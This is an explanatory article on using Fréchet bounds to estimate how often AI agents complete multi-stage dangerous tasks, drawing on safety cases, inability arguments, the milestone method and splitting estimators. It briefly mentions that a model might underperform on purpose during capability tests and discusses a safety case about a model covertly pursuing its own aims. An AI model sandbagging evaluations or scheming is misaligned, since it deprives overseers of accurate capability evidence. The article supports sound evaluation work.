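# Fréchet bounds on end-to-end success when the dependence between stages is unknown

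## Inability arguments and tests of separate stages

The Fréchet bounds are the lowest and highest possible probabilities that several events all happen, given the probability of each event but not how the events depend on one another. They matter in AI safety for tests of AI agents, which are language models running inside software that lets them execute commands, browse the web and work through a task over many steps. To estimate how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task, evaluators often split the task into stages, measure how often the agent passes each one, and multiply the rates. Multiplying the rates requires an assumption about how success at one stage relates to success at the next. Without that assumption, the probability of completing the whole task could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

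### Safety cases and inability arguments

Evaluators usually want such an estimate for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s had weakened confidence in fixed design rules. A safety case must state the acceptable level of risk and the conditions under which the argument holds. Their illustrative sketch for an AI system sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. They also report that critics think safety cases can create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence either way. Safety cases have nonetheless gained prominence in the policies of leading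 AI developers and in international research agendas, according to Feakins (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer might make into four categories. An inability argument claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. The other three claim that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would not cause the harm although it could (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisors vouch for it (deference). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define inability as being "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and observe that developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments, often without spelling them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability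 tests to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument.

Clymer and colleagues' standard form of the argument begins with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The red team lists strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safer to run and which the system should be able to do if it can carry out the strategies. In one example, the strategy is for an AI system to gain power by copying itself across the internet and earning money. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

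The developer next has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks despite serious elicitation, meaning attempts to bring out whatever ability it has. Clymer and colleagues ask for fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of the task. A model that fails under one prompt may do far better under another, and a more advanced one might underperform on purpose. The argument also requires that the fine-tuning works, that the system stays incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people and systems it stands in for.

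Any step in an inability argument can fail. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. It reasoned that the model would need both an awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and proxy tasks indicated that the model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that the model would need both. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone having to hide anything. More trials on the proxy tasks would not answer this objection, because it concerns the choice of tasks.

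Even where the proxy task is a perfect stand-in, an inability argument becomes harder to sustain as systems improve. The AI Security Institute advises that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the level considered dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an inability argument in its worked safety case for a coding agent, with the expectation that any future version will drop it. At some point, the claim that the agent cannot do the task becomes a claim that it rarely does, and the developer then needs to estimate how often.

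### What a run of failures can show

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines the success probability for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. Under this definition, outcomes vary between repeated attempts, but the probability stays the same. Changing the prompt, set of tools or grading rule may change the probability.

The direct way to estimate the chance of end-to-end success, meaning completion of every stage within one run, is to run the whole task many times and count. Suppose the agent fails all n runs. If its true success probability is p and the runs are independent of each other, the chance of seeing n failures is (1 − p)^n. For large p that chance is tiny, and the data speak against such a p. Choose a small error rate α and find the value of p at which the chance of n failures is exactly α:

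(1 − p)^n = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α)/n

This value is an upper confidence bound, which means that the procedure used to compute it from data gives a limit below the true value no more often than the stated error rate. With α = 0.05 the confidence level is 95%, which describes how the procedure performs over many uses. It does not mean that the true p has a 95% chance of lying below this particular limit. That claim would need some prior view of which values of p are plausible. Medical statisticians have the same problem with side effects that have not yet appeared, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small trials.

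Ten failures in ten runs give a 95% upper bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, so the agent could still plausibly succeed one time in four. A hundred failures in a hundred runs lower the bound to about 0.03. Because ln(1/0.05) is very nearly 3, the bound is approximately 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they have not yet seen a complication, and recommended it for n above 30. At n = 10 it gives 0.30, which is somewhat too high, but at n = 100 it is accurate enough for most purposes.

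The bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of runs, so ruling out rare success takes many runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 trials without a harmful result are needed to exclude a rate of 1% at a 5% error rate. By the same formula, it takes about 1,200 failed runs to exclude a rate of 1 in 400, and almost 30,000 to exclude 1 in 10,000. Nobody is likely to do 30,000 runs of an agent task that takes hours.

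Kaur also shows that a clean result on a smaller record, of 520 trials, hardly helps to tell a true rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. The result is 77% as likely at the first rate as at the second. Her subject is harmful answers to test prompts, but the arithmetic also applies to agents as long as the runs are independent.

Low success rates still matter because an attacker can try again. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give the chance that at least one of n independent full runs succeeds as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single run succeeds. With p = 1/400 and 400 runs, the chance is 63%. An evaluator who made only 100 runs of the same agent would see no successes about 78% of the time.

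### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around the cost in 2024. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) formalizes it as the milestone method. The method assumes that the agent can complete the task only by reaching given milestones in a given order. Each milestone marks the end of a stage.

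1. Split the task into its ordered stages.
2. Run the agent many times from the beginning up to the first milestone, and record the share of runs that reach it.
3. For each later stage, put the agent in a state as if it had already completed the earlier stages. Such a state is a prepared start.
4. Run the agent many times from prepared starts up to the next milestone, and record the share of trials that pass.
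5. Multiply the shares.

Evaluators have two ways to start an agent at a later stage with the earlier ones already completed. Phuong and colleagues had a person write a solution to the earlier stages. In their own trials, Højmark and colleagues instead picked at random from the agent's runs that had passed the previous stage, and let the agent continue from the saved record. The agent also kept that run's remaining message allowance, so the more messages it had used on one stage, the fewer it had for the next.

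Written as a formula, with M₁ to Mₖ for the milestones of a task with k stages, the estimate is

P(task completed) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Phuong and colleagues combine the stage results through a Bayesian calculation, and the plain product is a simplification by Højmark and colleagues.

The appeal of testing stages separately is easiest to see on a task with two stages, each of which the agent passes with probability 1/20. If multiplying these probabilities is correct, end-to-end success has probability 1/400. Out of 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first stage and provide almost no information about the second. The evaluator will most likely see no successes and get an upper bound of 3%, twelve times the true rate.

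The evaluator could instead run 100 trials of each stage. Each trial covers only part of the task, so this takes about as much work as 100 complete passes. About five trials should succeed at each stage, which is enough to estimate both rates roughly. If the true end-to-end success rate is 0.25%, the estimate from full runs has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the true value) of about 0.5 percentage points. The product of the two stage estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points.

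Højmark and colleagues argue that the product of the estimated stage rates never has a larger variance than the estimate from full runs, given equally many trials per stage. Their proof assumes that the true end-to-end rate is the product of the true stage rates. Lower variance is only an improvement if the estimate is also close to the true rate, and their own experiments found the product too low for many tasks that agents could also solve by other routes.

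Clymer and colleagues suggest that an inability argument can also use separate stages, by measuring performance on the components of a dangerous task to show a margin of safety, meaning how far the system still is from being able to do the whole task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that evaluations of dangerous capabilities frequently test by stages, but that these tests do not check whether success rates from prepared starts carry over to an agent that reaches those starting points by itself.

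### Events, conditional probability and independence

Whether the stage success rates can be multiplied to get the end-to-end rate is a question of probability theory. For example, a task might require an agent to rent a server and then get a copy of a language model working on it. If the agent fails to rent a server, the run has no result for the second stage. Suppose the evaluators rent the server whenever the agent fails to, and let it continue. Every run then has a result at both stages.

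An event is something that either happens or does not happen in a given run. Let A be the event that the agent rents the server unaided, and B the event that it gets the model working. The joint probability P(A and B) is the probability that both happen in the same run, which is end-to-end success without help. The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of B among the runs in which A happens:

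P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Events A and B are independent if the occurrence of A does not change the probability of B, so that P(B | A) = P(B). Their joint probability equals P(A) × P(B) only if they are independent.

Imagine 400 runs in which the agent passes each stage 20 times, a rate of 1/20. The successes can fall in different ways.

| Result of the run | Runs, if the stages are independent | Runs, if successes tend to coincide |
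|---|---|---|
| Passes both stages | 1 | 5 |
| Passes only the first | 19 | 15 |
| Passes only the second | 19 | 15 |
| Passes neither | 361 | 365 |

An evaluator who looks only at the stage rates cannot tell the two columns apart, because each stage succeeds with probability 1/20 in both. The probability of end-to-end success is 1/400 in the first column, where the stages are independent and P(B | A) is 1/20, and 1/80 in the second, where successes tend to coincide and P(B | A) is 1/4. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the second column, for instance if the agent reads the documentation carefully in some runs and skips it in others.

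The identity P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) holds whatever the dependence between stages, because it only rearranges the definition of conditional probability. The milestone method's formula has this form, so the formula itself does not assume independence. An evaluator assumes independence by measuring the second stage in fresh trials, with the first stage done by someone else, and using the result in place of P(B | A). Multiplying such stage success rates to estimate end-to-end success is called the product rule.

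Assuming that stages are independent leaves more room for error when a task has more of them. If an agent passes each of four stages with probability 0.1, the product rule puts end-to-end success at 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A developer could cite that figure in a safety case after a few hundred stage trials, whereas full runs would have taken tens of thousands. But even if all four rates are correct, multiplying them is justified only if the stages are independent. Without evidence of independence, the probability of end-to-end success could be as high as 0.1, the Fréchet upper bound.

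## What a stage success rate measures

The success rate of a stage can mean three things. The reach rate of a milestone is the share of full runs that reach it. The conditional rate of a stage is the share of full runs that pass it, counting only the runs that passed every earlier stage. The prepared-start rate of a stage is the share of trials that pass it when evaluators begin each trial from a prepared start. Reach rates and conditional rates each determine the probability of end-to-end success, but prepared-start rates do not.

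Suppose evaluators run a four-stage task in full 1,000 times. Separately, they test each stage 100 times from its prepared start. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity, we treat the shares as exact probabilities.

| Stage | Full runs that began it | Full runs that passed it | Reach rate | Conditional rate | Prepared-start trials that passed | Prepared-start rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
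| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 of 100 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 of 100 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 10 of 100 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 10 of 100 | 0.10 |

The three rates agree at the first stage, because its prepared start is the beginning of the task. They differ at the second stage, where 40% of the runs that passed the first stage succeed, but only 10% of trials from the prepared start do. This could happen if the agent is more careful in some runs than in others, since careful runs are more likely to pass the first stage.

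### Conditional rates and the chain rule

Ten of the 1,000 full runs complete the task, so the end-to-end success rate is 0.01. Multiplying the conditional rates gives the same answer:

100/1,000 × 40/100 × 20/40 × 10/20 = 10/1,000

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, because the runs that pass one stage are the same runs that begin the next. The general version of this calculation is the chain rule. Let Sᵢ be the event that a run passes stage i. The identity P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) covers the first two stages. Treating "S₁ and S₂" as a single event and applying the identity again brings in the third stage, and so on up to stage k:

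P(S₁ and … and Sₖ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₖ | S₁ and … and Sₖ₋₁)

The conditional rates already reflect any dependence between the stages, which is why the second rate in the table is 0.40 rather than 0.10.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that only runs that have passed every earlier stage contribute to a later conditional rate. The fourth rate in the table therefore comes from 20 runs out of 1,000. If no run had passed the first stage, the later conditional rates could not be estimated. An evaluator with enough full runs to measure all four rates has already counted the end-to-end successes, so multiplying the rates adds no information.

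### Reach rates and nested events

The milestones are nested, meaning that a run can reach each one only if it has reached the one before it. A run reaches all of them exactly when it reaches the last one, so the smallest reach rate, 0.01, is the end-to-end success rate. The Fréchet upper bound is the smallest of the probabilities, so for reach rates it equals the end-to-end success rate.

Multiplying reach rates is a mistake. In the table, it would give 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 8 in 10 million, when the true rate is 1 in 100. A failure at the first stage lowers all four reach rates, so multiplying them counts it four times.

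Reach rates help show where runs fail. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports them for robot-control models. On a block-ranking task, most of the models got a quarter of the way in 84% to 100% of runs but finished in only 0% to 8%. Two models, π₀ and OpenVLA-OFT, almost never finished, but π₀ got three quarters of the way in 40% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 6%. End-to-end success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

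Reach rates are nested only if the agent cannot skip a milestone. If it can, many successful runs may never pass the milestone with the smallest reach rate, so that rate may be lower than the end-to-end success rate.

### Prepared-start rates and a hypothetical event

Each of the 400 prepared-start trials in the table tests a single stage, so the trials contain no information about whether successes at different stages tend to occur together.

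To define the probability that all four stages succeed, we need four events that belong to the same run. Let Hᵢ be the event that the run would pass stage i if the evaluators put the agent in the prepared start for that stage. If a run fails at the first stage and never reaches the third, H₃ is still defined, but nobody observes whether it would have occurred. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) uses the same kind of hypothetical to define the outcome an agent would have if it took over from a fixed state. This is a potential outcome, a term from causal inference for the result a subject would have under a given treatment.

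The prepared-start rate of stage i estimates P(Hᵢ), the probability of one such event. The probability that all four events happen in the same run could take many values. If the events are independent, it is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If real runs pass each stage exactly when they would pass it from the prepared start, the full runs in the table give an estimate of 1 in 100.

The end-to-end success rate can be higher still. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which every attempt depends on one hidden variable. In a four-stage version of their example, a run has a favorable property with probability 0.1, and it passes every stage if it has the property and none if it does not. A fresh trial of any one stage from a prepared start then succeeds with probability 0.1. A full run also succeeds with probability 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives.

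In all three cases, the evaluators should expect about ten successes in a hundred trials at every stage. More trials would make the four rates more precise but would not show which case is true, so the Fréchet bounds are needed. They limit the probability that the hypothetical events all occur. The upper bound applies to real runs only if reaching a stage by its own work gives the agent no advantage over the prepared start.

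### How prepared starts differ from real ones

A prepared start may differ from the state an agent reaches by itself. Peng and colleagues list four changes evaluators might make: resetting the environment to a known correct state, repairing the state the agent produced, clearing the conversation history, and telling the agent what the next stage requires. Each change defines a different success rate. An agent might also pass the first stage with a valid solution that is incompatible with the prepared start for the second, for example by storing its data in another format. The two stage rates would then describe steps that no single run could contain, which Peng and colleagues call the cross-world composition problem.

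The differences can be large. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of 100 sequences of software bugs in which each fix builds on the last. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the earlier fixes were known to be correct, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own fixes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix when the earlier fixes were correct. On another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored roughly 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best score for continuous work on the same code was 38%. This comparison is less direct, because a prediction for the whole sequence that combines the separate scores should be lower than those scores.

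In both benchmarks, the prepared starts overstated how well the agents did in continuous work. An inability argument would be safer with that kind of error than with the one in the invented table, where the prepared starts understate the agent's performance.

Peng and colleagues propose a measure of the mismatch, which they call the horizon residual. With qᵢ for the prepared-start rate of stage i and rᵢ for its conditional rate, it is

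Γ = ln(q₁ × … × qₖ) − ln(r₁ × … × rₖ) = Σ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ)

Γ is positive when full runs succeed less often than the product of the prepared-start rates predicts, and negative when they succeed more often. For the table, Γ is ln(0.0001/0.01), or about −4.6. The first stage contributes nothing, the second −1.4, and the third and fourth −1.6 each. A large contribution from one stage does not prove that the cause lies there, since an early mistake may only start to matter later. The measure also becomes unstable when the predicted or observed success rate is close to zero, as it would be for most dangerous tasks that a developer claims an agent cannot do.

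### Starting from states the agent has reached

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by starting each stage from states that the agent reached by itself. Statisticians call this multilevel splitting. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces the approach to the early 1950s and describes it as breaking one rare event into several more likely ones, each conditional on the one before.

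For the four-stage task, the evaluators would first run the agent 100 times from the beginning and save its state whenever it passed the first stage. About ten runs would pass. The evaluators would then run the second stage 100 times, each time from one of those ten saved states, chosen at random. About 40 of these runs would pass, and the evaluators would draw the starting points for the third stage from those 40. The product of the four pass rates would be about 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.01.

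This procedure estimates conditional rates because the starting points occur about as often as they do in real runs. If careful runs are more likely to pass the first stage, more of the saved states will come from careful runs. The estimate for the fourth stage now comes from 100 trials, compared with 20 in the table, and the evaluators have made 400 single-stage trials instead of 1,000 full runs.

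*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes a version in which each successful run splits into a fixed number of copies. This version's estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) notes that, in practice, the simulation must be able to resume from an intermediate state with fresh randomness. For an AI agent, that means restoring its files, conversation history and any running programs. This is easy enough inside a container, but much harder if the agent has opened accounts on outside websites.

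*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes variants of splitting by how they choose the intermediate levels and produce new starting points. Fixed-level splitting sets the levels in advance, as evaluators do when they define milestones. Adaptive splitting chooses them during the test, usually by keeping a fixed fraction of the runs, the ones that got furthest. Subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate small failure probabilities, creates new starting points by randomly changing the successful ones. Højmark and colleagues describe the milestone method as closely related to subset simulation, but without the random changes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds an estimator on the adaptive variant, which needs a numerical score for how close each sample is to the rare event.

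All of these variants need some successes at the earlier stages. If none of the 100 runs passes the first stage, there is no saved state from which to test the second. If only a few pass, every later trial starts from one of those few states, including any flaws it has. If the agent has never passed the second stage, an evaluator who wants to test the third must build the starting point by hand, and so measures a prepared-start rate again. Developers who make inability arguments are often in this position, because the agents they are arguing about rarely or never get through the early stages.

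### Testing the milestone method against full runs

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues compared estimates from the milestone method with the results of full runs on ten tasks, six with GPT-4o and four with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the previous one. The tasks involved running Python code, using a terminal and solving logic and math problems. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 trials per milestone, starting the later stages from the agent's own successful trials.

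The full runs were graded in two ways. Ordered grading required the agent to submit the correct value for every milestone, in the right order, and the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The results, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Full runs, ordered grading | Full runs, outcome grading |
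|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 |
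| Double then double | 8 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 |

Under ordered grading, the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate did not contain the measured rate for one of the ten tasks, agent script. Under outcome grading, this happened for seven tasks, and the estimate was too low in all seven.

The two grading columns differ because in some runs the agent got the right final answer without submitting every milestone correctly and in order. For freon volume, this happened in 33 of 100 runs. Some agents took a route the researchers had not foreseen, such as calculating in marathons per hour when the milestone was in kilometers per hour. Others guessed an intermediate result, or found it and forgot to submit it. Starting states don't contribute to the gap, because both columns grade the same full runs.

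Some of the seven misses are small enough that chance could explain them. With 100 runs, a measured rate of 76% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the Collatz result is less than one point above its upper limit. Marathon pace is also close. But chance doesn't plausibly explain the misses on scavenger hunt, food sales or freon volume.

The milestone estimate and ordered grading require the same milestones in the same order, so little besides the starting state and chance could make their results differ. They agree fairly well on nine of the ten tasks, as expected when the starting points come from the agent's own runs.

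The exception, agent script, asks the agent to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of the 100 trials passed the first milestone, and the researchers judged all seven solutions to be of poor quality. When they tested the second milestone from a human-written solution, the overall estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, while the measured rate was 1%. Since the agent passed the first milestone about 7% of the time, it must have passed the second more than half the time when it started from the human's solution, and almost never when it started from its own.

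The measured rate of 1% is a single success in 100 runs, so it is hard to tell which of the two estimates was better. If the true rate were 4.3%, there would be a 7% chance of seeing at most one success. If it were 0.3%, the upper limit of the original estimate, there would be a 26% chance of seeing at least one. But changing only the starting point moved the estimate by a factor of about forty.

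This was also the only task with a low success rate. On the other nine, the agents succeeded at least 20% of the time under ordered grading, which is often enough to estimate the rate without the milestone method. Both models are now old, and the experiment provides little evidence about how the method performs on long tasks where success is rare.

### Reaching a state and succeeding from it

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often agents reach a given point and how often they succeed from there. It tests two models from different generations on a simulated security task in which an agent has to find a piece of information, carry out eight further actions, and then use the information to gain access. Some runs included a hint about which network services to use, and others included an uninformative message of the same length.

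| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the information, uninformative message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Found the information, hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Completed the task after finding it, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

The older model had trouble finding the information but almost always finished the task once it had the information. The newer model nearly always found the information without a hint but usually failed later in the task. A developer who used the older model's stage rates to predict the newer model's performance would have been wrong about both parts of the task.

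The hint helped the older model and hindered the newer one. Shao and colleagues tested a short message rather than a full prepared start, but their result is a reason to check, for each model, whether a prepared start makes a stage easier. Evaluators might assume it does, since it saves the agent work and often gives it extra information.

Liu and Qian went further by letting one agent continue from a state that another had reached. They used two versions of the same model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One had learned from demonstrations, and the other had received further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. In 120 runs each, the demonstration-trained version came within two actions of success 13.3% of the time and the reinforcement-trained version 82.5% of the time. Liu and Qian copied these states exactly and gave both versions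 two actions to finish from each.

The demonstration-trained version finished from 43.8% of the states it had reached itself and from 58.6% of those the other version had reached. The reinforcement-trained version finished from 96.0% of its own states and 93.8% of the other's. An agent's success rate may therefore depend on which agent reached the starting state, although the demonstration-trained version reached only 16 states, so the difference between 43.8% and 58.6% could be chance. By the chain rule, each version's end-to-end success is its reach rate multiplied by its success rate from its own states, which gives 5.8% for the demonstration-trained version and 79.2% for the reinforcement-trained version.

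Liu and Qian also warn against comparing agents only on the states each has reached. An agent that gets far only on easy tasks will have a high conditional rate, because the hard tasks have dropped out. This selection is another reason a conditional rate can exceed a prepared-start rate, even if the agent gains nothing from having done the earlier stages itself.

Finally, they tested whether success rates measured on one set of tasks could help predict results on another. They predicted how much more the reinforcement-trained version improves end-to-end success when it takes over from its own states than from the other version's. To do this, they combined reach rates from the target tasks with success rates from separate tasks of the same types. They predicted 20.7 percentage points and measured 24.2, with a 95% interval for the error from −7.2 to 14.2. The result is encouraging for rates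 of that size over a final stretch of two actions, but an error of one percentage point would be a hundred times larger than the product-rule estimate in the four-stage example.

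## The lower and upper bounds when dependence is unknown

Suppose evaluators know the probability of success at each of k stages, written p₁ to pₖ, but not how success at one stage relates to success at another. The probability that all k stages succeed in the same run then lies between two limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all k stages succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

The upper limit, also called the weakest-link bound, is the smallest stage probability. The lower limit, the Bonferroni lower bound, is one minus the sum of the stage failure probabilities, or zero if that is negative. Both limits hold for any events that belong to the same run, including the hypothetical event that a run would pass a stage from its prepared start. For now, we treat p₁ to pₖ as exact probabilities, not as estimates from a limited number of trials.

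### Why the bounds hold

A run that passes every stage must pass stage 3, so if stage 3 succeeds in 70 of 100 runs, at most 70 runs can pass every stage. The same reasoning applies to each stage, so the upper bound on the probability of end-to-end success is the smallest stage probability.

The lower bound comes from counting failures. Let fᵢ = 1 − pᵢ be the probability that stage i fails. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. To see why, go through a large number of runs and count every failed stage. A run with one failed stage adds one to the count, and a run with three adds three. The count is therefore at least as large as the number of runs with any failure, which means that

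P(at least one stage fails) ≤ f₁ + … + fₖ

All stages succeed exactly when none fails, so

P(all k stages succeed) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + … + fₖ) = p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)

If the failure probabilities add up to more than one, the right-hand side is negative, so the lower bound is zero because a probability cannot be negative.

For example, three stages with success probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have failure probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The failure probabilities add up to 0.6, so the lower bound is 0.4. The upper bound is 0.7, and the product rule gives 0.504. Ten runs are enough to show how the same stage rates can produce either bound.

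| Stage | Success probability | Runs that fail it, if failures never coincide | Runs that fail it, if failures coincide as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Runs that pass all three | | 7 to 10 | 4 to 10 |

Six runs fail something in the first arrangement, but only three do in the second.

### Dependence that reaches each bound

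The upper bound can be reached for any number of stages and any success probabilities if one random number determines the outcome of every stage. Each run starts by drawing a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and it passes stage i exactly when U is at most pᵢ. Stage i then succeeds with probability pᵢ. All the stages succeed exactly when U is at most the smallest pᵢ, which happens with probability min(p₁, …, pₖ).

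In this construction, a run that passes a hard stage also passes every easier one. Probability theorists call this kind of dependence comonotonic. If all the stages are equally hard, they succeed together or fail together, as in the hidden-variable example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues. An agent that refuses the whole task in 90% of runs and completes it in the other 10% would fit this pattern.

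To reach the lower bound, the failures must overlap as little as possible. We can arrange this by joining the ends of the interval from 0 to 1 to form a circle and choosing a point U uniformly at random on it. We then lay arcs of lengths f₁, f₂, and so on end to end around the circle, one for each stage. Stage i fails exactly when U lands in arc i. No arc is longer than the circle, so each stage fails with the required probability.

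If the arcs' lengths total at most 1, the arcs don't overlap, and the uncovered part of the circle has length 1 − (f₁ + … + fₖ). Runs that land there pass every stage. If the total is more than 1, the arcs wrap round and cover the whole circle, so every run fails at least one stage and the probability of end-to-end success is zero. In *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités*, Fréchet (1940) used a random point on a segment in a similar way to prove that events with given joint probabilities exist.

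Every value between the bounds is also possible. In the three-stage example, suppose one third of runs follow the arrangement that gives 0.7 and the rest follow the one that gives 0.4. The stage rates stay the same, and the probability of end-to-end success is 0.7/3 + 2 × 0.4/3, or 0.5. This is close to the product, 0.504, even though the stages are not independent, so an end-to-end rate near the product does not prove independence.

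### Why three or more stages cause no difficulty

Statisticians often state the Fréchet bounds for numerical variables instead of events. If each stage produces a score, and a run passes a stage when its score is at or below some threshold, then the joint distribution function gives the probability that a run passes every stage, for any choice of thresholds. The Fréchet bounds are lower and upper limits on this function.

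Rüschendorf (2017), in *Improved Hoeffding–Fréchet bounds and applications to VaR estimates*, notes that the upper limit is always a joint distribution function, but the lower limit is one only for two variables and in rare cases with more. The circle construction still reaches the lower bound for any number of stages.

Three stages that each succeed with probability 1/2 show why there is no contradiction. The lower bound is zero for all three together, and also for any two of them, since 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. A single distribution that reached the lower bound at every choice of thresholds would have to reach it for each pair, because setting a threshold that every run meets removes that stage from the calculation. No run could then pass two stages, so the three success probabilities could add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.5.

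But an evaluator measuring end-to-end success needs the lower bound at only one choice of thresholds. If stages 1 and 3 succeed in the same half of the runs and stage 2 succeeds in the other half, no run passes all three, so the joint probability is zero, which equals the lower bound. Stages 1 and 3 succeed together half the time, far above the lower bound for that pair, but this does not affect the result. Rüschendorf gives the general theorem that both bounds are sharp for a single joint event, meaning that no better bounds follow from the same information.

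### History and names

The inequalities are much older than the name "Fréchet bounds". *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* lists two classical works on whether numerical statements about overlapping classes are consistent: Augustus De Morgan's *Formal Logic* (1847) and George Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854).

One of Boole's examples was a field opposite his window, which could flood when the River Lee or the tide was high. He reasoned that the probability of a flood is at least the larger of two probabilities, that of a flood with the river high and that of a flood with the tide high, and at most their sum. These limits hold whether or not high water in the river and high tides tend to coincide.

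Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, credit the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet with the first systematic treatment, in 1935. The title of his paper, *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935), refers to the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can be added. For events that may overlap, addition gives only a limit. According to Boros, in *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, Fréchet established sharp bounds on the probability that at least one of several events happens. Applied to stage failures, they are

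max(f₁, …, fₖ) ≤ P(at least one stage fails) ≤ min(1, f₁ + … + fₖ)

Subtracting each part from one and reversing the order gives the bounds on end-to-end success. Five years later, Fréchet called independence a convenient but narrow assumption and wrote that many researchers had recently tried to do without it.

Accounts differ on who first proved that the lower bound is sharp. Boros's attribution implies that Fréchet did, whereas Rüschendorf claims the first proof for himself, in work he dates to 1981. Although Rüschendorf is writing about distribution functions, the two accounts are hard to reconcile because sharpness at any one choice of thresholds follows easily from the result for events.

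Boole had also asked more generally how large or small the probability of one combination of events can be, given the probabilities of others. Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 how to solve this problem by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. With four stages, a run has 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The unknowns are the probabilities of these patterns, which cannot be negative, must add up to one, and must agree with the four stage success rates. The Fréchet bounds are the smallest and largest probabilities that these constraints allow for the pattern with four successes.

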